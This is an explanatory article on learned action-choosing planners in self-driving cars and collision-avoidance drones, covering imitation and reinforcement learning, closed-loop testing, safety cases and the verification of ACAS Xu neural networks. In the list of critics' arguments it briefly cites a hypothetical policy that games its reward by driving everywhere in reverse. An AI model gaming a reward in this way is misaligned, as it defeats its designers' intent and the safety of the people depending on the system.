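# Learned planners in aircraft and vehicles: AI that chooses actions in safety-critical systems

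## What it means for a machine to choose actions

An autonomous vehicle or aircraft can complete a journey with little or no human supervision. Its software has to identify what is around the machine and then decide how to respond. Many such systems already do much of the identification with machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples or practice instead of following hand-written instructions. In a learned planner, a model trained on data or in simulation also chooses the machine's actions, such as turning, yielding, overtaking, braking or pulling over. A rule-based planner instead chooses actions using hand-written rules, search or optimisation.

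Neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers set by training, have been used for steering since at least 1989. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a network from that year that turned a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a smaller range image into a steering direction. ALVINN could follow a road, but it did not have to decide whether to yield to other road users. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), research has since moved on from lane-following to how well learned driving holds up over long stretches, among other road users and in rare but dangerous situations. In aviation, the European Union's safety agency, EASA (2026), opened a consultation in June 2026 on draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, a way of training software to choose actions, and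 extends to operations with no human present.

### From sensors to brakes

Engineers usually divide the work into layers. For example, a self-driving car is travelling down a two-way city street at 40 km/h, 25 metres behind a cyclist riding in the same direction at 18 km/h. Beyond the cyclist, a delivery van is parked at the kerb, and another car is coming the other way. At these speeds, the self-driving car would reach the cyclist in about four seconds.

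Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) first take raw measurements, which perception software turns into a list of objects, such as a moving cyclist, a stationary van and an oncoming car. Prediction software then estimates what each of them will do. The cyclist will very probably swing out to pass the van, but might stop, and somebody might open the van's door.

The *behavioural layer* comes next and decides what the car should do. The car could stay behind the cyclist until both have cleared the van, or it could overtake at once, before the cyclist reaches it. *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a stop line, where the behavioural layer commands the car to halt, monitors the other traffic and lets the car go when its turn comes. The layer outputs a short instruction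 such as "stay behind".

Motion planning turns that instruction into a path with a speed at every point. The path must be physically possible for the car, tolerable for its passengers and free of collisions. A control system then operates the throttle, brakes and steering to follow the path, correcting small errors along the way. Route planning, the layer above all of these, chose the street by finding the path with the lowest total weight through a graph of the road network, and it does not take the cyclist into account.

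*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets European approval rules for fully automated vehicles, draws a similar line based on time. It separates tactical functions, which play out over seconds and include lane choice, gap acceptance and overtaking, from operational functions, which play out over milliseconds and include steering to keep in lane. Deciding whether to pass the cyclist is tactical, while braking because the cyclist has just fallen off is operational. An aircraft has the same chain with different parts at the ends. Its sensors pick up another aircraft, software projects that aircraft's path, the behavioural layer chooses to turn, climb or carry on, and a flight control system moves the control surfaces.

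For a long time people wrote the behavioural layer by hand, usually as a finite state machine, which is a list of modes ("follow lane", "change lane", "negotiate intersection") with rules for switching between them. Paden and colleagues report that most teams in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through a mock town, used one. A state machine for this street might switch from "follow cyclist" to "overtake" whenever the oncoming car is more than a set number of seconds away. Such a rule is easy to read and check, but it doesn't account for the van door until someone adds it.

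The layers are a convention, and the boundaries between them are not always clear. Some recent designs, which engineers call end-to-end, train a single system to turn sensor data into a driving path. That system still has to choose whether the car waits or goes.

### Policies and how engineers train them

A *policy* is a function from a system's situation, called its *state*, to the action it takes. For the car, the state consists of the positions and speeds of the car itself, the cyclist and the oncoming car, along with the van's position and the layout of the street. An *action* is anything the policy can command, from a coarse instruction such as "stay behind" to a precise steering angle. A policy need not be learned, since a hand-written state machine is also a policy.

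A policy is usually written π: S → Dist(A), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and Dist(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions. In the same state, a policy may therefore wait nine times out of ten and overtake the tenth. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and also distinguishes policies by memory. A memoryless policy acts on the current state alone. If the cyclist glanced over a shoulder a second ago, which often comes before a move outward, a memoryless policy can use the glance only if the state includes some record of it. Much of what matters is never in the state. Sensors can measure the cyclist's position but not the cyclist's intentions, and Paden and colleagues describe planners that handle this by assigning probabilities to the possible intentions.

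*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy recorded expert behaviour. Engineers record human driving, pair each situation with what the driver did in it, and adjust the network to match the driver's actions as closely as possible. Kapse classes this as supervised learning, the method also used to train image classifiers, with the driver's action in place of the image label. The policy learns to leave cyclists room because the recorded drivers did, so engineers don't have to define how much room is enough. The right action also depends on where the car is headed, so engineers often add a command such as "turn left" as an input. Kapse stresses the weakness that no collection of recordings includes every situation.

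*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical *reward*. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, describe the problem using a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the state that follows when the system takes a given action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each such step. A designer might give the car a small positive reward for every metre of progress and a large negative one for a collision. The policy is trained to maximise the total reward over time, so it can learn to wait behind the cyclist now rather than get stuck beside the van later. Distant rewards usually count for less than near ones. The method doesn't need human driving to copy, but it needs an enormous amount of practice, and most of this takes place in simulation because practising around real cyclists would endanger them. Some developers start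 with imitation and refine the result by reinforcement. The choice of reward matters a great deal because the policy learns only what the reward favours.

### Four differences from classification

Anyone with a clear view can check whether the object ahead is a cyclist, but there are often several right answers to what the car should do next. Guan and colleagues write, "Driving decisions are not single-label predictions." A recorded path shows only what one driver did on one occasion, and treating it as the correct label can lead a network to choose seriously wrong actions. Suppose half the recorded drivers moved two metres out and overtook the cyclist, while the other half stayed directly behind. A network that minimises its average squared distance from the drivers' choices will settle on the mean, one metre out. None of the drivers did that, and it leaves the car neither directly behind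 the cyclist nor far enough out to overtake properly.

Several recent tests are designed to allow more than one right answer. *PlanContext* (2026) defines a set of valid behaviours for each scene and navigation instruction, and checks whether the planned path is in that set. *MTR-VP* (2025) uses a measure from the robotaxi company Waymo that compares a plan with three paths scored by human raters. A plan close enough to one of them gets the higher rating, and the score falls exponentially outside that margin. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) scores plans by the kind of manoeuvre they resemble, giving one point for driving off the road without a crash and many more for a manoeuvre like the expert's. These measures are fairer to a car that waits when the recorded driver overtook, but unlike a label for "cyclist", they depend on somebody's judgement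 of which behaviours are valid.

An action also changes the next input. If a classifier under test mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian in one picture, the next picture is unaffected. But if a driving policy steers thirty centimetres closer to the cyclist than a human would, the cameras a moment later show a nearer cyclist, at a different angle and perhaps wobbling. Human drivers seldom get into that position, so the recordings used for training hold few examples of how to get out of it, and the policy's next choice is likely to be worse. Researchers call a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use *distribution shift*; here the policy's own driving causes the shift. Guan and colleagues note that under imitation learning, such errors can compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. There is little time to correct them, since a car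 at 40 km/h covers eleven metres a second. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From bits to atoms* that in machines with bodies, physics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it.

Once a classifier runs in a moving car, its errors affect the images it receives next, as a planner's do. If it misses a cyclist, for example, the car will drive closer. But engineers can still check the classifier one picture at a time, because whether a picture shows a cyclist doesn't depend on what the car does next.

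This is why researchers distinguish two kinds of test. An *open-loop* test gives a component recorded or fixed inputs and scores each output separately, without letting it affect later inputs. For example, it might measure how close a planned path is to the one a human driver took. A *closed-loop* test lets the component's actions change the situations it meets next, in a simulator, on a track or on the road. Open-loop tests take little computing time and are easy to repeat, but according to Guan and colleagues, they cannot measure recovery from the policy's own mistakes and can reward shortcuts. If the recorded driver was already slowing down behind a cyclist, a model can score well by continuing to slow, whether or not the cyclist influenced its output. Closed-loop simulation exposes such shortcuts, but it takes more computing time and may be unrealistic. For example, if a simulated cyclist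 holds a fixed line however close the car comes, a planner that overtakes badly will look competent.

A planner that renews its plan ten times a second makes sixty choices during a six-second overtake, and together they can cause harm even if no single choice does. Suppose the car pulls out while the oncoming car is still far off, eases back when the cyclist swings round the van, and then brakes because the oncoming car is now close. An assessor who saw each moment alone might approve all three choices, but together they leave the car beside the cyclist, in the path of the oncoming traffic. Imrie and colleagues conclude that engineers should look for safe behaviour in the sequence of steps, since it is hard to define for single pairs of state and action. In their example, a small delivery vehicle must cross hazardous zones. Entering one may do no immediate damage, but spending a total of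 about twenty time steps inside them endangers the goods.

Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety analysis cannot leave out a disturbance merely because its probability is 5%, since it may still occur during a long drive. If a gust pushes a cyclist outward on one overtake in twenty, and the overtakes are independent, a car has a better than even chance of meeting such a gust within fourteen overtakes.

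The last difference is that a planner's safety requirements are harder to separate from those of the whole vehicle. Safety engineers normally begin with a requirement on the whole system and derive narrower ones for its parts. From "the car must not hit cyclists", they might derive that the detector must find a cyclist at sixty metres in all but a small share of pictures. A single miss need not cause harm, because tracking software carries objects over from one picture to the next. Engineers can measure the detector against that requirement without moving the car. The planner's requirement is almost as broad as the whole car's, because the planner has to get the car past the cyclist and the van without hitting or endangering anyone. Imrie and colleagues find that for reinforcement learning, the requirements on the component overlap with those on the system, and overlap completely when the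 component fully controls the vehicle. A component that only steers has narrower requirements. The same should apply to a planner whose commands a simpler, trusted monitor can override, an arrangement known as run-time assurance.

*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports a discussion among safety engineers and researchers in April 2024 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The participants held that safety is a property of a system, not of a machine-learning component, so a "safety metric" for the component alone is a contradiction in terms. On that view, a planner's score, however high, cannot establish that the car is safe and has to be used as part of a larger argument.

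### Operational design domain and safety case

Any such argument must be limited to an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as places, speeds, weather, time of day and kinds of traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, below a certain speed and not in heavy snow. If the van and the cyclist are on a street outside that city, nobody has promised that the car will handle them.

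A situation can lie inside the domain a system was designed for and still be one the model has not learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with road signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car for the European market. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never have learned the sign because only a handful of training pictures showed it. The equivalent for a planner would be a cargo bicycle towing a trailer on an ordinary weekday street. The car should cope with it, both legally and by design, but few of the drivers whose behaviour it copies may ever have passed one. The planner also faces a gap that the sign detector does not, because every object in the scene may be familiar while their arrangement, or the car's own position among them, is new.

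A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the street in question, its top claim might be that the car passes cyclists safely within its domain. Supporting claims would cover detection range, the space the planner leaves and what happens when a sensor fails, each with test results and the assumptions those results depend on. Hodge and colleagues add that someone has to approve the case before the system goes into service, and that its owners have to keep it up to date afterwards because streets and traffic change. A United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and these also take a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

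The difficult step in the safety argument for a learned planner comes near the bottom, where a requirement such as "leave the cyclist enough room" has to be translated into terms that apply to a neural network. The requirement describes streets and people, while the planner is a very large set of numbers. The Dagstuhl participants counted this translation among the unsolved problems, along with the safety of decisions in situations that nobody foresaw. They were more hopeful about proofs for decision-making than for perception. Experiments in proving properties of decision-making and path-planning components had already succeeded, but proofs about networks that process images seemed out of reach to them.

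### Arguments for and against learned planners

Much of the dispute comes from a mismatch that Fulton and Platzer identify. Proof works best on simple systems, where an analyst can predict every possible behaviour, but people value AI because it can handle situations that nobody predicted.

- The variety of situations on the road is effectively unlimited, so hand-written rules for all of them become unmanageable, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) contends.
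- Learned policies improve with data, to the point where models that have trained on millions of hours of driving respond sensibly to roadworks and emergency vehicles without any explicit programming for them.
- They cope better with interaction, such as the wordless negotiation between a driver and a cyclist over who goes first, because they can pick up patterns that nobody has managed to write down.
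- They can exceed human speed or skill, since a policy that learns by trial and error has no human example to hold it back.

Critics make five.

- Designers cannot specify the intended behaviour completely enough to train for it or to test it.
- Small errors compound, because each one carries the machine further from the situations it learned in.
- A policy can collect a high reward in ways its designers never wanted, like the delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues imagine, which learns to drive everywhere in reverse.
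- Simulation differs from the world, so skill in one may not carry over to the other.
- Nobody can trace a learned decision back to a requirement, which means that when the car crowds the cyclist its engineers may be unable to say why.

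## Collision avoidance for drones: neural networks in place of a decision table

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for the rare occasions when pilots and air traffic controllers fail to keep aircraft well apart. TCAS dates from the 1970s and tells pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration has since developed a family of successors, ACAS X. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also tell an aircraft to turn. Once a second it compares the drone's position and course with those of a nearby aircraft, the *intruder*, and issues one of five *advisories*: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second), or "clear of conflict", meaning no action is needed. ACAS Xu aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, which Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified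 Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The system uses seven numbers to choose one of five instructions, which is a small decision compared with passing a cyclist on a city street. If researchers can prove that any learned planner is safe, they should be able to do so for this one, and they have been trying since 2017.

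### How the table works

ACAS Xu was designed around a lookup table with seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction from the drone's nose, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table holds a score for each advisory at each point on a grid of input combinations. Because sensors are imperfect, the system considers several likely situations in flight. It looks up the scores at the grid point nearest to each situation, averages them, and issues the advisory with the best average score.

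The scores come from a *Markov decision process*, a model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, with known probabilities. In this one, near-collisions have large negative rewards and alerts have small ones, since a system that alerts constantly is a nuisance. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out how dynamic programming solves such a model. Every score Q starts at zero, and the computer repeatedly updates each one:

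Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for giving advisory a in state s. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The maximum is the score of the best advisory in s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the scores converge. Each pass carries the penalty for a collision one step further back in time, until dangerous advisories have low scores in the table even for states long before the aircraft meet.

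Suppose, using invented numbers, that a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If "clear of conflict" leaves a 1% chance of a near-collision, it scores −10. A weak left turn that cuts the chance to 0.1% scores −2, so the system issues the turn. But if "clear of conflict" leaves only a 0.1% chance and turning would halve it, the scores are −1 and −1.5, and the system issues no alert. A table built this way minimises the expected penalty, so it leaves a small risk of collision in place when an alert would have a higher expected penalty.

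Since its choices come from optimisation, the table counts as a rule-based planner, even though nobody wrote its entries by hand.

### From one table to 45 networks

The decision table was too large for older certified avionics. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores for the horizontal advisories. Reducing the number of grid points by a factor of 180 still left 120 million points with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes. The older avionics would need a version smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. The team tried decision trees, which repeatedly split the data by thresholds, but trees of up to 100 megabytes still chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states.

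Julian and colleagues did much better with a neural network trained to reproduce the table's scores. This network is a learned planner that imitates a computed expert instead of a human one. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, a small error can change which comes first, so the team penalised the network more heavily for undervaluing the table's best advisory or overvaluing the others. The network preserved 90–94% of the table's turning advisories with this weighted penalty, compared with 72–74% with an ordinary squared-error penalty. The finished network took up 2.4 megabytes and disagreed with the table in about 2% of all grid states.

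It also took fifty times as long to run as a table lookup. The team solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. The system uses those two inputs to pick a network and feeds it the other five. The network outputs a score for each of the five possible advisories. Julian and colleagues describe networks with six layers of 45 neurons each, while the set that most later researchers have tested has six layers of 50.

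In ten million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table. The difference is about 21 near-collisions in ten million encounters, too few to count as an improvement, but the networks were evidently no worse by this measure. They gave slightly fewer alerts and reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often (3.1% against 2.7%). An earlier set of 45 networks was clearly worse than the table, at 1.846 in 10,000. The team closed that gap by changing how it prepared the training data. Julian and colleagues warned that simulation covers only a finite number of encounters, so it can't guarantee what a network will do in the rest.

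### Proofs about single outputs

Another approach is to prove statements about every input in a region. Katz, Barrett and colleagues built a tool for this, *Reluplex* (2017), and tried it on the 45 networks. Each neuron in these networks passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, a function called a ReLU. If we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether any input breaks a given rule. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Reluplex avoids checking them all by temporarily letting a neuron's input and output violate the ReLU function during the search, then repairing the mismatch. It splits a neuron into separate "on" and "off" cases only after five repairs. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds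 it had calculated were enough to determine whether the rest were on or off.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. Reluplex verified this property *open-loop*, by searching for an input that would violate it and showing that none existed in any of the 42 networks tested. This took just under eight hours in total. Because the tool used rounded arithmetic for speed, Katz and colleagues did not claim perfect soundness.

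Writing the properties was also hard. One required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. It failed on 35 networks. The researchers then judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That may well be right, but people had to decide after the proof attempt whether the network or the requirement was at fault.

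The networks have since become a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 problems based on them and allows 116 seconds for each. The original running times ranged from seconds to days.

### Why a correct output can still lead to a collision

A system could satisfy all of these properties, which Julian and Kochenderfer call "only sanity checks", and still fly into other aircraft. For example, with an intruder dead ahead, a network could advise a weak left turn one second and a weak right turn the next. It would satisfy the property about intruders ahead because it always advises a turn, but the drone would carry on almost straight. The property doesn't cover the direction of the turn, whether it comes early enough or what the next advisory will be.

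A proof of safety has to include the motion of the aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer did this with *reachability analysis*, which computes every situation a system can get into. They divided the possible encounters into small cells, used a verification tool to find every advisory a network could give within each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could occupy one second later. They repeated this until a collision cell became reachable or the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

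Not all of the real ACAS X systems were public, so the researchers built simplified open-source imitations. One gives turning advisories and uses 40 neural networks with 25 neurons per layer. It fixes the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. The analysis, which took 227 hours of processor time, proved that the two aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart if the intruder flies straight and the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. The proof failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly. It also failed when both aircraft had the same speed, but the method's approximations caused that failure, and the analysis found no actual collision.

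In a second system, which gives climb and descent advisories, Julian and Kochenderfer found a failure much like that of the imaginary network above. They assumed the pilot might take three seconds to respond. The system would advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb. Once the aircraft had risen above the intruder, the system would switch back to advising a climb. Such reversals could continue until the two aircraft met. Adding a rule against a second reversal restored the safety proof.

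### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop safety of the 45 original networks across their full range of speeds, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. They made the conditions as easy as they reasonably could. The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. The drone also keeps a constant speed, follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". The sensors make no errors. A real system would face much harder conditions, but Bak and Tran reasoned that it should at least be safe under these.

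Their method works backward from collisions. They took every situation in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided these by position, speed, heading and previous advisory into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They kept only the earlier situations in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, then went back another second. If no earlier situations remain, that group of collisions can't happen. If the search reaches a situation where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (about ten nautical miles), beyond the system's range, an ordinary starting position leads to a collision.

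Bak and Tran analysed a version of the system that rounds its measurements to a grid before passing them to the networks, which makes the number of possible inputs finite. They could then run a network on each input instead of reasoning about its neurons. Whenever they found a collision in the rounded system, they replayed it with the original networks and exact measurements. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process always ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original system.

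Finding a collision in the original system usually took less than a minute. In one case, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is flying at only 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113, and the intruder still passes within 310 feet of the drone. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an additional "do not turn" advisory might fix this.

The second case troubled Bak and Tran more. An intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, nearly ten times the drone's speed, along a line that the drone is already moving away from. For seven seconds the system correctly outputs "clear of conflict". It then advises a right turn and keeps the drone turning right for most of a minute, through nearly 90 degrees, until the aircraft are about 250 feet apart. Given the starting positions and speeds they list, the two aircraft would have passed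 more than 4,000 feet apart if the drone had flown straight. As with the badly judged overtake of the cyclist, no single step looks absurd, because a weak turn is easy to defend when a fast aircraft is coming up behind.

The other two cases Bak and Tran describe in detail come from attempts to make the proof succeed by restricting the speeds. With a fast drone, at 964 feet per second, the system keeps advising a right turn for the last few seconds, when turning less would apparently have avoided the intruder. With a slow intruder, at 390 feet per second, an encounter of more than two and a half minutes goes wrong near the end, when the advice changes from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder crosses directly behind the drone, and the number for its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's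 input scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

### A limited proof, and what random testing missed

Bak and Tran proved the system safe for one range of drone speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers the version that rounds its inputs, not the original networks. It also applies only to a very fast drone. When they searched speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision at 964.

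They then asked whether ordinary testing would have found the same problems. They ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an early evaluation of the networks. They ran 100 batches for aircraft at the same altitude and 100 for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking. The simulations turned up an average of 17.07 unsafe paths per batch in the first case and 0.07 in the second, so most batches in the second case would have turned up none.

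The random tests also missed whole regions of the problem. In 150 million runs with both aircraft at the same altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, while the backward search had found one at 390. When vertical separation changed, the fastest drone in any simulated collision flew at 343 feet per second, compared with 964 in the search. A tester with only the simulation results might have concluded that the danger was limited to slow drones and very fast intruders.

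These figures shouldn't be compared directly with the near-collision rates that Julian and colleagues reported. Their simulations included sensor noise and aimed to reproduce realistic encounters, while Bak and Tran sampled evenly from all permitted speeds and angles. Realistic encounters are the better guide to how many collisions a system will prevent overall, but an average can hide collisions that the system causes, such as the tail chase. A system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one still scores very well.

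One objection to the counterexamples is that the aircraft fly implausibly fast. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum ground speed in the published ACAS X standards as 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. The intruders in the first three counterexamples, including the tail chase, exceed that limit. The objection also applies to the proof, because almost all of the drone speeds it covers are above the limit. But it doesn't excuse the networks' failures. The slow intruder in the fourth counterexample flies at about 230 knots, well within the limit, and the networks' training covered all of the speeds that Bak and Tran used.

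### Did the networks inherit their faults?

Bak and Tran report no test of the original table on the same encounters, so their results don't show that replacing it with neural networks made a safe system unsafe. The table may have had the same faults, since a network that copies a table accurately also copies its mistakes.

There are reasons to suspect that the table had unsafe cases. It was built to minimise expected cost. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that such a method weighs the risk of a near-collision against the cost of alerting, whereas reachability analysis checks whether a collision is possible at all. In simulation, the table's near-collision rate was almost the same as the networks'. Jeannin, Ghorbal and Kouskoulas worked out the conditions under which ACAS X's climb and descent advisories are provably safe, and found cases where the real, table-based system's advice at the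 time conflicted with them. That was a different table, but it shows that using a table doesn't guarantee safety.

The table had the same five advisories as the networks, so the lack of a "do not turn" option in the first case comes from the design they share. The jump at 180 degrees looks more like a fault of the networks. Christensen and colleagues found that networks made many more errors on turning advisories than on climbing and descending ones, and they think this is partly because standard networks handle such a wrap-around badly. They propose using the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs, because these don't jump. Finding out whether the table would also fail in the tail chase would require replaying the encounter on it, a simple experiment for anyone who has the prototype's data.

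The table would also have been hard to prove safe. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the core table for climb and descent advisories has more than 29 million regions, giving at least half a trillion cases to check, so they verified a mathematical model instead. Earlier proofs had assumed that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre within limits, even unhelpfully, and proved conditions under which the other aircraft can always avoid a collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses an ACAS X model to show how a safety proof can carry over when engineers restate the model in another form. These proofs apply to a table or a network only where its advice stays inside the region proved safe.

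### Keeping part of the table

Christensen and colleagues describe another response to the networks' errors, proposed by Damour and colleagues in 2021, which is to find the errors in advance and store the right answers. Damour and colleagues divided a reduced version of the problem, with both speeds fixed, into 304,000 boxes, and used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Where they couldn't confirm agreement, they kept the table's entries. In flight, the system checks these entries first and runs the network only if it finds no match. Unlike run-time assurance, this method corrects only disagreements found beforehand.

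Christensen and colleagues built such hybrids, called safety nets, for the simplified open-source systems. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored every error, so the combined system matches the table at all of them. Between grid points, the system rounds to the nearest one. For turning advisories, the networks alone matched the table at 99.65% of points, and the whole hybrid took up 4.76 mebibytes. They argue that matching the table at every grid point would meet several of the objectives in European aviation guidance.

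They compare the hybrid's size with the 4 gibibytes that the real ACAS X needs, a reduction of almost a thousandfold, but the simplified table was already much smaller, with about 2.15 million grid points. Since the hybrid outputs only the best advisory and discards the scores, a plain list with one byte per point could store the same advisories in about 2 megabytes, less than half the hybrid's size. Compression would matter far more for the full system, which by their estimate has over a billion states for each of its parts, but nobody has yet shown how large a safety net for it would be.

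The guarantee also doesn't ensure safety where the table is wrong. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the specification, so a hybrid counts as correct if it always matches the table. If the table's advice would turn a drone back into the path of a faster aircraft, the hybrid will give the same advice and still pass every check.

Closed-loop verification has advanced more slowly. The collisions that Bak and Tran found rule out a full safety proof for the 45 original networks, so researchers must either train better networks or prove something weaker. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) proves something weaker for the simplified climb and descent networks. It models the aircraft's motion as random and derives probabilistic guarantees instead of ruling out every collision. This approach suits a system whose designers accepted some risk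 from the start. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found no existing tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems. Their own survey of the field mentions no closed-loop proof for a full-scale ACAS Xu network.

The published standard still relies on tables. *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), from EUROCAE, the European body that sets standards for aviation equipment, describes algorithms that use optimised lookup tables, with one module for climbing and descending and another for turning. A standards catalogue lists it as current, along with RTCA's American counterpart of the same title (2020). The networks that Bak and Tran tested were compressed from an early prototype, so the collisions in their tests are not evidence of a fault in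 the system that the standard describes.

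## Learned and hand-written driving planners compared in simulation

The collision-avoidance networks had an advantage over most driving planners because they copied a table with an answer for every grid point, including situations that a well-flown drone would never get into. A driving planner trained by imitation learning copies recordings of people, which cover only the situations those people drove into. Since 2023, researchers have compared such planners with hand-written ones on the same simulated streets. At first the hand-written planners performed much better. Learned planners have since closed much of the gap, and some of the gap turned out to depend on how the simulator moves the other cars.

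### How small copying errors add up

Suppose a policy is trained to imitate human drivers and, in the situations those drivers met, picks a different action from theirs with probability ε. It makes T choices in a row, and each step has a cost from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy's expected extra cost compared with the drivers would be at most Tε. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the bound grows with T²ε because a policy's choices affect its later inputs.

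Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because it has to get the t − 1 earlier steps right. In the worst case, the mistake takes the car somewhere no recorded driver ever was, and the policy never gets back on track. It then pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which comes to T − t + 1. Adding up all the possible times of the first mistake gives the expected extra cost:

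Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · ε · T = T²ε

The inequality holds because the sum has T terms and none of them is larger than ε times T.

At ten choices a second, T = 100 is ten seconds of driving. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10. A policy that agrees with the human driver 99.9% of the time could therefore incur up to a tenth of the maximum possible cost of 100. Summing the expected cost over all 100 steps, assuming the policy never recovers from its first mistake, gives about 4.9, so the bound is roughly twice the sum.

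The cost grows much more slowly if the policy is also accurate in the situations that its own driving leads to. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate in those situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with the expert driving all T steps and hands them to the policy one at a time. Each handover adds cost only when the two disagree, which happens at rate ε, and each disagreement adds at most u, so T handovers add at most uTε. If u is 1, the same numbers give 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 instead of 10. Over twenty seconds, the earlier bound rises to 40 and this one to 0.2.

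Both are worst-case bounds, and a real policy may do far better than either. The second depends heavily on u. A car that has drifted thirty centimetres towards a cyclist can steer back within a second or so, which keeps u small. But if a car has pulled out in front of oncoming traffic, even an expert may be unable to prevent a crash. Then u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

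Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to make a policy accurate in the situations its own actions lead to. Engineers first train a policy on an expert's driving. They then let the policy drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert for the right action in each one. They add these answers to the training data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat, keeping the policy that performs best in validation. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a bad policy can't hurt anyone. On a real street, engineers would have to let the car drift towards a cyclist so that the expert could label the correct steering.

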